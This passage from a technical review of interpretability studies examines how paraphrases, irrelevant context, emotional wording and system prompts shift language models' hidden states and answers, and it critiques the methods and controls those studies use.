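To test new styles of paraphrase, they withheld two styles at a time from training. S/T on the withheld styles ranged from 1.13 to 3.32, with the lowest values for simplified and verbose sentences and the highest for questions and passive sentences. When atoms trained on Qwen's paraphrases and edits were tested on Mistral's, their S/T fell by 32% to 69% but stayed above 1.

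The hardest test used 210 sentence pairs from an outside collection in which the paraphrases stay close to the original wording. The table compares the results with those from the main dataset.

| Model | Test | Learned atoms | Random directions | Learned ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Main | 1.63 | 0.71 | 2.3 |
| Qwen | Outside | 1.61 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| Mistral | Main | 1.27 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
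| Mistral | Outside | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.1 |

The atoms' S/T was as high on the outside pairs as on the main dataset. But random directions did nearly as well on the outside pairs, so the atoms improved on them by only 9% to 22%. The atoms' large advantage in the main test may depend on the kind of paraphrase they were trained to be insensitive to. Entity swaps again had the lowest S/T, at 0.65 to 1.15, compared with 2.26 to 4.02 for predicate changes.

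The random values also reverse the earlier result for the whole vector. When the paraphrases changed little of the wording, the meaning changes moved the state further. The pairs come from only 21 anchors, but they support the suspicion that paraphrases often produce more drift simply because they alter more of the text.

If the atoms kept meaning and discarded wording, they should make it easier to match a paraphrase to its anchor. Ahtesham and Zhong tested this by searching for the closest of the 1,400 anchors to each paraphrase. In Mistral, the closest anchor was the correct one 45.8% of the time using the atoms and 44.0% using the full hidden state. The atoms also did slightly better in Qwen, but worse in the other five models. They always did better than the same number of PCA directions, so they compress the state well but usually don't improve on it.

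### Adding and removing atoms

Ahtesham and Zhong next tested whether the atoms affect the model's predictions. They took 500 pairs of an anchor and a meaning-changing edit and described each displacement with up to 32 atoms. In the deletion test, they subtracted this description from the edited sentence's last-token state and checked whether the next-token prediction moved towards the anchor's. In the injection test, they added it to the anchor's state and checked for movement the other way. They scored progress as

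*R* = 1 − KL(target‖after) / KL(target‖before)

If the divergence from the target prediction falls from 2.0 to 1.8, *R* is 0.1. The median *R* ranged from 0.07 to 0.29 for deletion and from 0.08 to 0.28 for injection.

Two controls for deletion had almost no effect. Changes of the same size along atoms that weren't part of the description gave medians between −0.007 and 0.005. Changes along the right atoms, but with the amounts shuffled among them, gave medians between −0.013 and 0.008. The effect therefore depends on which atoms change and how much each one changes, not just on the overall size of the change.

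This doesn't establish that the atoms isolate meaning. The description approximates the difference between the two states, so subtracting it brings the edited state closer to the anchor state, whether the difference is in meaning or wording. PCA directions rebuilt the displacements almost as accurately and might produce a similar effect. Better controls would be to delete and inject PCA descriptions, and to repeat the test with paraphrases instead of edits.

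### An independent test

Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, asked a closely related question about sentence pairs from PAWS-X, a multilingual version of the scrambled-word dataset PAWS. In the English test, paraphrases and non-paraphrases had almost the same word overlap, so overlap alone could not distinguish them.

Deng first ran the two sentences through the model separately, as every drift measurement does. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and the Qwen2.5 models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, the cosine between the last-token states gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Deng also trained a probe on the products and absolute differences of the two states' coordinates after PCA. The probe could emphasize some directions and ignore others, much like a method that separates wording from meaning, but its AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.62.

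When Deng put both sentences in one prompt, a linear probe on the final state scored 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one reduced this to chance. The models can therefore detect whether two sentences match when both are in the same prompt, though a simple comparison of the sentences' separate states barely reveals it.

The separate states do contain some of the information. A small network trained on about 49,000 pairs reached 0.68 to 0.87 when it read the separately computed states of every token. The states may therefore encode the relevant differences in a form that no fixed set of directions captures well.

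PAWS pairs are unusually difficult, but the pattern was similar for duplicate questions from Quora, which Deng balanced so that neither word overlap nor the first question revealed the answer. When the model read the questions separately, the cosine similarity of their states gave AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62. Reading them together raised the AUROCs to 0.80 to 0.83. Deng didn't test the atoms themselves, so these results don't directly contradict the other study, but they make it less likely that a fixed projection can remove the effects of wording in general.

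### What counts as the same meaning?

Every method that learns from labelled examples depends on someone deciding which rewrites keep the meaning. *Invariant Atoms* includes questions and commands among its paraphrase styles, but its dataset also lists a change of intent as a meaning change. Turning "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats" into "How do domestic cats hunt?" keeps the meaning, since both ask for the same information. But turning "The shop sells apples at 3 dollars each" into "Does the shop sell apples at 3 dollars each?" changes the intent, because the first gives the model a fact and the second asks for one.

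If the training labels treat such rewrites as paraphrases, the second loss trains the atoms not to respond to a difference that should affect the reply. It is unclear how often this happened. Ahtesham and Zhong inspected a sample of the generated sentences but didn't use the inspection to filter the dataset. In Qwen, the question versions produced the smallest response of all eight styles along random directions, so they are unlikely to explain why paraphrases moved the state further overall. Training new atoms without the question and command versions would show how much the results depend on these labels.

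Other researchers define sameness more strictly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) instructed its paraphrasing model to keep questions as questions. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators judged whether each pair of prompts required the same task, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), human judgments of about 1,250 paraphrase pairs agreed with an automatic filter in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

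Some rewrites are ambiguous, so even careful checking cannot always settle whether they keep the original meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of "I saw the man who was holding a telescope" and "I saw the man with a telescope". The second sentence can mean the same as the first, or it can mean that the speaker was looking through the telescope.

Whether a change counts as wording or meaning can also depend on the task. *The Wording Effect* counts entity substitution as harmless if the correct answer stays the same, while *Invariant Atoms* counts an entity swap as a change of meaning. The answer to the shopping problem is still 22 dollars if pears replace apples throughout, so a direction that records the type of fruit is irrelevant to that answer, but it would contain the answer if the question were which fruit John bought.

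## What does an inserted distractor do to hidden states?

A distractor leaves the wording of the question unchanged, so nobody has to judge whether the meaning has been preserved, as they would with a paraphrase. Experiments suggest that an irrelevant sentence before the question adds traces of its own words to the last-token state and, separately, weakens the question's support for the correct answer in that state.

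### Five kinds of added context

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts added context into five classes. It illustrates each class with the change it causes in the logit of "Berlin" for the prompt "The capital of Germany is". A token's logit is its score before the model converts the scores into probabilities.

| Class | Text before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
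|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

Golden context states the correct answer and counterfactual context states a wrong one, so neither is a distractor. The other three classes of context give no evidence about Germany's capital, but related context raises the logit and the other two lower it.

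*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across facts about capitals, currencies, fruit colours and other subjects. The table gives the paper's averages for Llama-3.1-8B. The "context word" is the answer in the added sentence, such as "Paris", or the random word itself.

| Context | Logit of the correct token | Logit of the context word | Probability of the correct token |
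|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +0.75 | +4.08 | 39% to 47% |
| Irrelevant | −1.23 | +4.92 | 38% to 35% |
| Random | −1.17 | +4.01 | 38% to 34% |

A token that has appeared in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the output, whether or not it is relevant. Niu and colleagues call this effect contextual entrainment. Random context raises the token's likelihood about as much as related context does.

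Related context can still help by clarifying the question. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came before the prompt, the model's top answers included "Spanish".

However, the shared topic may not explain the improvement. For questions about a country's language, related context raised the correct token's average probability from 23% to 56%, and irrelevant context did the same. Adding either sentence may make a plain factual continuation more likely. For questions about which continent a landmark is on, related context instead lowered the probability from 36% to 28%.

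Niu and colleagues measured logits, not hidden states, but the logits can change only if the last token's final-layer hidden state moves. That state can therefore move while the answer improves.

### How irrelevant context weakens the right answer

Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect of irrelevant context through five base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. They compared each question alone with the same question preceded by a sentence of about 12 tokens or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100. They excluded paragraphs that mentioned the subject, the answer or closely related words. In a separate test with prefixes of 1 to 300 tokens, the effect on the correct token's logit levelled off at about 50 tokens.

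The paper's main metric is the change in the correct token's logit, which can overstate the harm if other tokens' logits fall too. The paper also reports the difference between the correct token's logit and the highest competing logit, which is more informative.

| Model | Short prefix: logit | Short prefix: lead | Long prefix: logit | Long prefix: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
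| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct token's logit by 1.45 but reduced its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28, because the competitor's logit fell nearly as much. In Qwen, the short sentence helped. Long paragraphs reduced the lead in all five models.

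In the first step of their account, information about the subject is preserved. Feedforward layers add associated information to the state at "Germany", pushing it towards words connected with that country. This push was effectively the same after an irrelevant prefix. The feedforward layers also did this for the prefix's own tokens, pushing the state at "Computers" towards words connected with computers. The test covers only these word associations, so the state at "Germany" may have changed in other ways.

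Some attention heads copy the prefix's words into the last-token state. Swapping one word in the prefix for another while holding the attention weights fixed shifted the heads' output towards the new word. Copying is strongest when the prompt repeats an earlier cue, as in "A B … A", where the head promotes B. Removing the cue left between 7% and 26% of the copying.

Copying doesn't explain the lost support for the correct answer. Blocking eight copying heads from attending to the irrelevant prefix changed the correct token's logit by about 0.1 in Pythia and by 0.01 or less in the other models.

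The loss appears in other heads, which the paper calls intrusion heads. The team selected 20 heads per model that attended to the irrelevant prefix and whose direct support for the correct token fell when the prefix was present. They then split each head's output into the part from the prefix and the part from everything else. The table shows the change in support for the correct token after a short prefix, summed over these heads.

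| Model | Total change | Part from the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 |

The prefix contributes almost nothing against "Berlin". Support falls because the heads contribute less from the question. The team chose these heads because their support fell, so the fall is expected, but the selection did not require it to come from the question. In Llama and Mistral the fall is also very small, so these heads can't account for much of the total effect there.

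Competition may explain the smaller contributions, since attention to the prefix is taken from other tokens. In GPT-2 XL, some of that attention came from the words that state the relation, such as "capital". In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of it came from the first token, which carries little information about the question. The largest loss in those two models was in what the heads read from the last position. A more likely cause of that loss is that the last-token state had already drifted before the heads read it.

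The loss of support for the correct token may also have little to do with the distractor's content. When Kukreja and colleagues compared irrelevant prefixes with neutral filler of the same length, the extra copying remained, but the difference in support for the correct token was much smaller. A clear loss remained only for long prefixes in Qwen and GPT-2 XL. Almost any text before the question may therefore weaken the question's contribution, while the distractor's content determines which wrong words gain support.

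Niu and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads that promote context words in questions about capitals and found 36 out of 1,024. Switching those heads off lowered the distracting word's average rank in the model's predictions from about 38th to about 1,290th. These copying heads appear to be separate from the intrusion heads, since none of the 36 is among Llama's top 20 intrusion heads.

Zheng and Shi (2026) found in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* that many copying heads are shared across types of fact, whereas Niu and colleagues concluded that each type has its own. Heads selected using a mixture of 19 relation types restored the correct answer's lead slightly better, on average, than heads selected for each type separately.

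### Restoring the clean state

Kukreja and colleagues also tested whether undoing the changes restores accuracy. They used two sets of maths problems with irrelevant facts (GSM-DC and GSM-IC), questions with extra Wikipedia paragraphs (HotpotQA) and medical questions with extra abstracts (PubMedQA). They scored each repair as

recovery = (repaired accuracy − distracted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − distracted accuracy)

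On GSM-IC, Llama solved 64% of the clean problems, 47% of those with a distractor, and 59% after one of the repairs. That repair recovered 12 of the 17 percentage points lost, or 71%.

The first repair is a form of activation patching. At each step of the answer, it replaces the last-token state in the distracted run with the last-token state from a run without the distractor. The second repair blocks attention from the last position to the added context in about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of all heads. The team chose these heads once, on factual questions, and left out heads that retrieve answers from useful context.

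| Task | Clean last-token state | About ten heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 96.7% | 57.3% |
| GSM-IC | 108.8% | 58.5% |
| HotpotQA | 85.5% | 48.5% |
| PubMedQA | 99.3% | 63.3% |
| Average | 97.6% | 56.9% |

The 97.6% is weak evidence about the mechanism because the replacement happens when only two layers remain to run. Counting from zero, it takes place at the input to layer 30 in Llama, Mistral and Pythia, which have 32 layers, and layer 26 in Qwen, which has 28.

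At the very end of the model, the same replacement would by construction recover 100% of one-token answers, whatever the distractor had done. The logits depend only on the last token's final state, so replacing the distracted state with the clean one gives exactly the clean logits. With two layers left, the last position can still attend to distracted states at other positions, so recovery isn't guaranteed, but little computation remains that could change the answer.

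The team repaired one third of the layers at a time by replacing all attention and feedforward outputs at the last position. Where the prefix had lowered the correct token's logit, repairing the first third of the layers recovered at most 22% of the drop, the middle third 25% to 74%, and the last third at least 69%. Most of the damage therefore seems to reach the last-token state after the first third of the model.

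Restoring clean values also removes part of the benefit of useful text. Replacing only the attention outputs in the middle third erased 33% to 87% of the correct token's gain from golden context.

Masking heads is a better test because it isn't guaranteed to work and doesn't need a clean run. But its average recovery is less certain than it appears. On the PubMedQA conditions with results for every repair, masking recovered 45% rather than 63%, and using that lower figure would reduce the four-task average to about 52%. Masking 20 heads, including some that also retrieve useful context, recovered only 31%.

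On the factual questions used to find the heads, masking ten of them raised the correct token's logit in Llama by only 0.009 after short prefixes and 0.015 after long ones. Changes this small don't explain a gain of 12 percentage points on maths problems, so the mask may help there for a different reason.

### Adding context round by round

*Shadows in the Attention* tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The study added one snippet of context per round for 15 rounds and compared each model's behaviour with its behaviour without added context. One series used relevant snippets, mostly accurate but with a few subtle errors, and the other used irrelevant or misleading ones.

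Only one of the paper's four drift measures, Cos-Drift, uses hidden states. It is the cosine distance between last-token states, typically in the final layer. The other three measures use attention. Ent-Drift is the change in attention entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread. JS-Drift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new attention weights, and Spearman-Drift is the correlation between the rankings of those weights.

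The paper reports that all four measures grow and then level off after about five to seven rounds. It also concludes that relevant context generally moves the hidden state further than irrelevant context does. It bases this on results such as Llama-3 8B's final Cos-Drift, which is 0.2116 with relevant context and 0.1977 with irrelevant context, but the full results are less consistent.

| Round | Llama-3 8B, relevant | Llama-3 8B, irrelevant | Qwen2.5-7B, relevant | Qwen2.5-7B, irrelevant |
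|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.239 | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.302 |
| 9 | 0.222 | 0.177 | 0.234 | 0.307 |
| 15 | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.228 | 0.273 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, irrelevant context moved the state further in every round listed. Llama's drift under relevant context rose from 0.193 in the first round to 0.239 in the third and then declined. Llama's Ent-Drift was still rising at the end, from 1.25 in round 7 to 1.46 in round 15.

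JS-Drift levels off at about 0.69, close to the largest possible Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is ln 2 (0.693) when using natural logarithms. The paper takes this plateau as a sign that attention has "locked" onto the added context. But it compares prompts of different lengths by padding the shorter list of attention weights with near-zero values, which pushes the result towards the maximum. If attention is perfectly even in both prompts, going from 20 tokens to 400 gives a divergence of 0.59, and going from 20 to 4,000 gives 0.68, although only the length changes.

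The reported values fit this explanation. In round 3, JS-Drift under relevant context was 0.686 in nearly every model, which is hard to explain if the metric reflects how each model processes the content. Entropy has a similar problem, since spreading attention evenly over 400 tokens instead of 20 raises entropy by ln 20, or about 3.0.

Every round adds both distraction and length, so the design can't separate their effects. That would require a control series with neutral text of the same length, which the paper doesn't report. Cos-Drift compares single last-token states, so it avoids the artefact that length creates in mean-pooled states, but longer prompts may still move the last-token state for reasons unrelated to the content.

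The paper's link between drift and false answers is also doubtful. From round 7 onwards, the answers' BERTScore similarity to the reference answers is identical to four decimal places across the listed models, at 0.8228 for relevant context and 0.8119 for irrelevant context. Different models are unlikely to produce answers with exactly the same scores.

### Length or distraction?

Studies of accuracy differ on how much length alone matters. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the facts of a problem and the question. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word at that length, but its accuracy on them fell by 24%. Performance also fell when the filler was only spaces, and when a mask hid the filler from attention but left the later tokens at their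 shifted positions.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether masked filler is a fair control for length. The model had to find one number in a long text, such as the "secret code" of a river. At about 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's results depended heavily on the filler.

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral text, visible | 96% to 99% |
| The same text, masked | 48% to 54% |
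| Statements giving other codes | 11% to 21% (8,000 to 32,000 tokens) |

Masking the text did far more damage than leaving it visible, probably because the mask creates long gaps in position that did not occur in the model's training. Spaces are also a poor control, since they lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0% on multiple-choice questions with 4,096 tokens of filler, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

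Liu also measured how much attention reached the statement with the correct code. Across five models, the amount explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the statement had lost about half of its usual attention, then rose steeply. A distractor may therefore change the internal computation considerably before the answer gets worse.

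These results don't show that length is harmless. Liu tested retrieval in small models, while Du and colleagues also tested problems that require reasoning. Length and misleading content may also matter at different stages. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that the first misleading passages do the most damage, and that once there are many of them, shortening the context helps more than changing their share. A plateau across rounds could therefore mean that further distractors add little, even if nothing limits how far the hidden state can move.

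### Which documents move the state most?

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared types of content more directly. They gave three models each question with one document that was relevant, distracting (on topic but without the answer) or random (retrieved for a different question). The random documents came from the same collection, so their length should be broadly similar. Yeh and Li then compared final-layer states at the last prompt token with those for the question alone.

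Random documents moved the hidden state most, often further than documents that contained the answer. This drift was associated with refusals to answer. The table shows Gemma 3 27B's responses to trivia questions it could answer without any document.

| Document | Instruction-tuned: correct | Instruction-tuned: declined | Base: correct | Base: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% | 3.1% | 92.4% | 3.4% |
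| Distracting | 8.5% | 61.8% | 79.5% | 4.7% |
| Random | 1.7% | 97.6% | 89.4% | 3.8% |

In the base model, most of the drift from random documents disappeared, and so did most of the refusals. Adding unrelated text therefore doesn't automatically cause large drift. Instruction tuning taught the model to refuse when the document doesn't contain the answer. A refusal begins with different words from an answer, so the final last-token state has to move a long way to predict them.

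The base model's results also show that the size of the drift does not indicate how much harm a document does. Random documents lowered its score by 3 percentage points compared with relevant ones, while distracting documents lowered it by 13. Other studies also found that on-topic distractors do more harm than random documents. *MUDDLE* (2026) matched the two types for length and found a small such effect in GPT-5 mini, whose accuracy with random documents stayed close to normal. In *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score across 11 benchmarks from 77.8 to 70.8, while distractors written to resemble useful evidence lowered it to 48.0.

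The layers at which the states separate may help explain this. In Llama 4, the states for random, relevant and distracting documents all overlapped at layer 12. Those for random documents formed a separate group by layer 23, but those for relevant and distracting documents began to separate only much later and still overlapped at the end. Yeh and Li judged the overlap mainly from two-dimensional plots, so states that overlap there may be further apart in other directions.

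Yeh and Li also gave the models a relevant document together with three random ones. The last-token state stayed close to where it was with the relevant document alone, although the prompt was several times as long. Gemma's accuracy on the same trivia questions fell only from 90.4% to 87.7%. With three distracting documents instead of random ones, it fell to 82.6%.

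## What does a change of framing do to hidden states?

A distractor shouldn't change a model's reply, but a change of framing often should. A model that has to answer as a Shakespearean actor must choose different words, which requires its hidden states to change. Experiments with emotional language, reversed questions and system prompts all found consistent drift in hidden states. Much of this drift may come from the words of the framing or the reply it asks for, so the drift doesn't establish that the model represents the problem differently.

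### Emotional language

Dokme and colleagues built their test of tone from 900 problems: 400 from GSM8K, 300 from MultiArith (another arithmetic benchmark) and 200 science questions from ARC-Challenge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite each problem in six emotions. In one original problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours at 18 mph, and the task is to find how far he is from home. In the disgusted version, he drives west for "a disgusting 5 hours" and has to "slobber his way back east". Qwen2.5-3B gave the correct answer, 54 miles, for the original, but answered 234 miles, the total distance driven, for the disgusted version.

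For one control, the trained model turned each emotional version back into neutral prose without seeing the original. For the other, DeepSeek-V3 lengthened each original with bland filler, such as "his comfortable house" and "exactly 5 hours". The table shows average accuracy for the twelve open-weight models when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| Benchmark | Original | Emotional | Neutralised | Paraphrase with filler |
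|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| MultiArith | 86.6% | 83.7% | 87.8% | 86.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.5% | 76.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% |

Neither control lowered scores much, so rewording and extra length don't explain the loss. The strongest models lost less than the headline range of 2 to 10 points. GPT-5.4 lost between 0.3 and 1.5 points, depending on the benchmark and the prompt.

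In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Dokme and colleagues then averaged the final-layer hidden states over each problem's tokens and measured the cosine distance from the original. The losses in this table are averages over all eighteen models and the three benchmarks.

| Version | Cosine distance from the original | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.260 | 6.4 |
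| Fear | 0.262 | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 0.190 | 4.1 |
| Anger | 0.186 | 2.6 |
| Surprise | 0.215 | 2.4 |
| Joy | 0.207 | 1.9 |
| Neutralised | 0.069 | 0.5 |
| Paraphrase with filler | 0.036 | 0.5 |

The emotional versions moved the average state by 0.22, about three times as far as the neutralised versions and six times as far as the paraphrases. Disgust and fear caused the most drift and the largest losses in accuracy. This pattern does not hold among the other four emotions, where joy moved the states further than sadness but reduced accuracy by less than half as much. Across all six emotions, the rank correlation between drift and accuracy loss is only 0.49.

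### How much of the distance comes from the emotional words?

Because these are mean-pooled states, added words such as "disgusting" and "revolting" can move the average even if the states at "5 hours" and "18mph" stay where they were. Let *a* be the average of the *n* original states and *b* the average of *m* added ones. If the original states don't move, *b* is no longer than *a* and *m* is smaller than *n*, the cosine distance can be at most

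1 − √(1 − (*m*/*n*)²)

Emotional rewrites averaged 1.16 times the length of the originals on ARC-Challenge and 1.53 times on MultiArith. These ratios give limits of about 0.01 and 0.15, both below the measured 0.22.

But these limits could be higher. An average over a few similar words can be a longer vector than an average over a whole problem, because the hidden states cancel less. If *b* is one and a half times as long as *a*, the limit for MultiArith rises to 0.39. The rewrites also replace words, so they contain more new tokens than the change in length suggests. Reporting the distances for each benchmark would help, since added words should matter much less on ARC-Challenge.

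The neutralised versions are a more informative control than the filler paraphrases, which keep most of the original sentences intact. The neutralised versions are rewrites of rewrites and often restructure the sentences, yet they moved the average state by only 0.069. Restructuring alone therefore seems to cause little of the drift. The remaining explanation is the emotional vocabulary and its effect on the surrounding states.

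The way Dokme and colleagues selected rewrites may have widened the gap. They trained five versions of the rewriting model and, for each problem and emotion, kept the valid rewrite least like the original, as measured by BERTScore. They didn't select the paraphrases this way. The candidates' scores were within 1% to 3% of each other, so the effect is probably modest.

A linear probe distinguished the emotional versions from all the others at least 99.9% of the time. It may simply have detected words such as "revolting", whose states are included in the average. It also identified the filler paraphrases fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.89, although those paraphrases did almost no harm.

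Comparing the states at the numbers and at the final question in both versions would show whether emotional language changes how the model processes the problem itself. It would also be useful to measure drift for styles that sound odd but don't reduce accuracy. Dokme and colleagues rewrote the problems in archaic and bureaucratic English, and neither style lowered the accuracy of the two models they tested. A third style, which described decay and grime without any emotion words, lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. The team recorded no hidden states for these rewrites. If archaic English moved the states as far as disgust does, the size of the drift could not explain the errors.

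The errors suggest that emotional language partly acts as a distractor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted four models' wrong answers by cause and attributed 30% of the errors on emotional versions to language that drew the model away from a key number or relation. Dokme and colleagues stress that this is 6.7 times the share for the original problems, but it is only about twice the 13.8% share for the filler paraphrases.

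### Asking which options are right or which are wrong

*StateSwap* frames a multiple-choice question in two ways. One prompt tells the model to reason step by step and pick the correct options, and the other tells it to pick the wrong ones. The experiment compares the hidden states at the marker token that ends both prompts.

To find where the two framings differ most, the experiment divided each marker state into overlapping slices of coordinates. For each slice, it projected the states onto one direction and computed Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the framings divided by the standard deviation of that difference across questions. It then kept the layers that scored at least 80% of the maximum, which were layers 11 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 21 to 40 in GLM-4-9B. The selection used 50 training questions, so it didn't depend on the test results.

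A search this wide could find a separation by chance, so the analysis was repeated ten times with the "correct" and "wrong" labels shuffled. The separation then stayed low at every layer, so chance doesn't explain the peak in the middle layers. But this check can't show what the difference reflects.

The obvious explanation for the difference in marker states is that the prompts request different outputs. If the answer is A, one reply should list A and the other should list B, C and D. The model must track which list to write, so the marker states would differ even if it evaluated the options identically. *StateSwap* uses this pair of prompts rather than a contrast such as Chinese and English instructions because it keeps the question, options and language fixed. This removes several confounds, but not the difference in requested output.

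A better pair of prompts would end with the same request. Both could ask for the letter of the correct option, and one could also tell the model to rule out the wrong options first. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) kept the output format fixed while changing what the prompt emphasised, but it examined only the models' answers, not their hidden states.

*StateSwap* also tested whether the marker states affect the reply. At every layer in the selected range, it replaced the marker's state under one framing with its state under the other, then let the model continue. The table shows the results before and after the swap. The MMLU results cover 17 of its subjects, and MedQA-CH is a set of Chinese medical exam questions. Agreement is the number of questions answered correctly under both framings divided by the number answered correctly under at least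 one.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, "correct" prompt | Accuracy, "wrong" prompt | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 65.5% to 66.5% | 65.4% to 66.3% | 75.5% to 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedQA-CH | 77.1% to 80.3% | 74.4% to 77.5% | 78.1% to 81.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU | 66.5% to 69.2% | 68.7% to 72.4% | 73.0% to 78.2% |
| GLM-4-9B, MedQA-CH | 75.9% to 76.8% | 73.5% to 77.9% | 78.7% to 82.5% |

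If the marker's state determined which list to write, the swap should have made the models confuse correct and wrong options. Accuracy rose instead, perhaps because later tokens can still attend to the instruction in the prompt. So the request for a different list can't be the full explanation.

But the swap helped in both directions, which is strange. If one framing led to better judgments, its state should improve the other framing's answers, and losing that state should make its own answers worse. The scoring may explain part of the gain. Each framing had two wordings, and a question counted as correct only if both replies were right. Suppose each wording produces right answers to 80 of 100 questions, and both replies are right on 70 of them, so the score is 70%. If the swap raises that overlap to 75, the score rises to 75%, even though each wording still produces only 80 right answers.

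Combining the framings without changing any hidden states worked about as well. On MedQA-CH, a vote over all four unmodified replies scored 80.2% for Qwen and 78.9% for GLM. A vote over the four swapped replies scored 81.6% and 79.5%, or about 14 more correct answers for Qwen and 6 more for GLM out of 1,015 questions.

Replacing the marker's state with zeros or random values disrupted the replies much more than the swap did, so the swapped state's content matters. A closer control would use the marker's state from the other wording of the same framing. If that raised accuracy too, the gain would have little to do with the contrast between right and wrong options.

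### System prompts

Developers often place a system prompt before the user's message to set the model's role or rules. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 20 system prompts on 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each of 100 questions, they used CKA to compare the hidden states of the question's tokens with and without a system prompt. They averaged the CKA values over the questions and calculated the share of layers with an average below 0.95. The table gives this share for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

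| Category | Example | Layers with CKA below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

Prompt length doesn't explain the order, since the safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8. The gap was also large in Llama-3.1-70B, at 81.5% for persona prompts and 9.1% for safety prompts.

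A linear probe could still identify the category of the system prompt with 97.8% average accuracy, compared with 21% by chance. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions but don't change their computation much in response, and that this explains why users can so often get around the instructions.

The choice of questions seriously weakens this argument. The questions covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. A persona affects every reply, but a rule about refusing requests for violence doesn't apply to ordinary questions, so a model that applied the rule correctly should show low drift on them. Testing the safety instructions properly would require harmful requests.

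The threshold also needs a different justification. Usama and Chang report that CKA under identical prompts averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003, and place the 0.95 threshold about 300 standard deviations below that average. The correct figure is (0.997 − 0.95)/0.003, or about 16. A CKA of 0.95 is still far outside the noise, but the choice of that threshold remains arbitrary. In the 14 smaller models, the share of affected layers ranged from 0% to 54.5% with a threshold of 0.90 and from 10.3% to 81.8% with a threshold of 0.99, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

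Short questions can also raise CKA. Under Murphy and colleagues' approximation, unrelated random data would have a CKA of 0.996 for a 15-token question in a model with 4,096 coordinates. The bias should be smaller for real hidden states, but a debiased CKA might still show more change.

### Shifts that CKA ignores

Uniform shifts don't affect CKA, so a safety prompt could add the same long vector to every state in the question and leave CKA at 1. The probe's results are consistent with this. Usama and Chang trained it on the displacements, which include any such shift, and it was at least 85% accurate at every layer, even where CKA was close to 1.

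The probe may also have scored well by recognising individual system prompts, without learning anything general about safety or personas. The data covered 19 prompts with 100 questions each, split into five parts for cross-validation. Unless all of a prompt's examples stayed in the same part, the probe could be tested on prompts it had seen in training.

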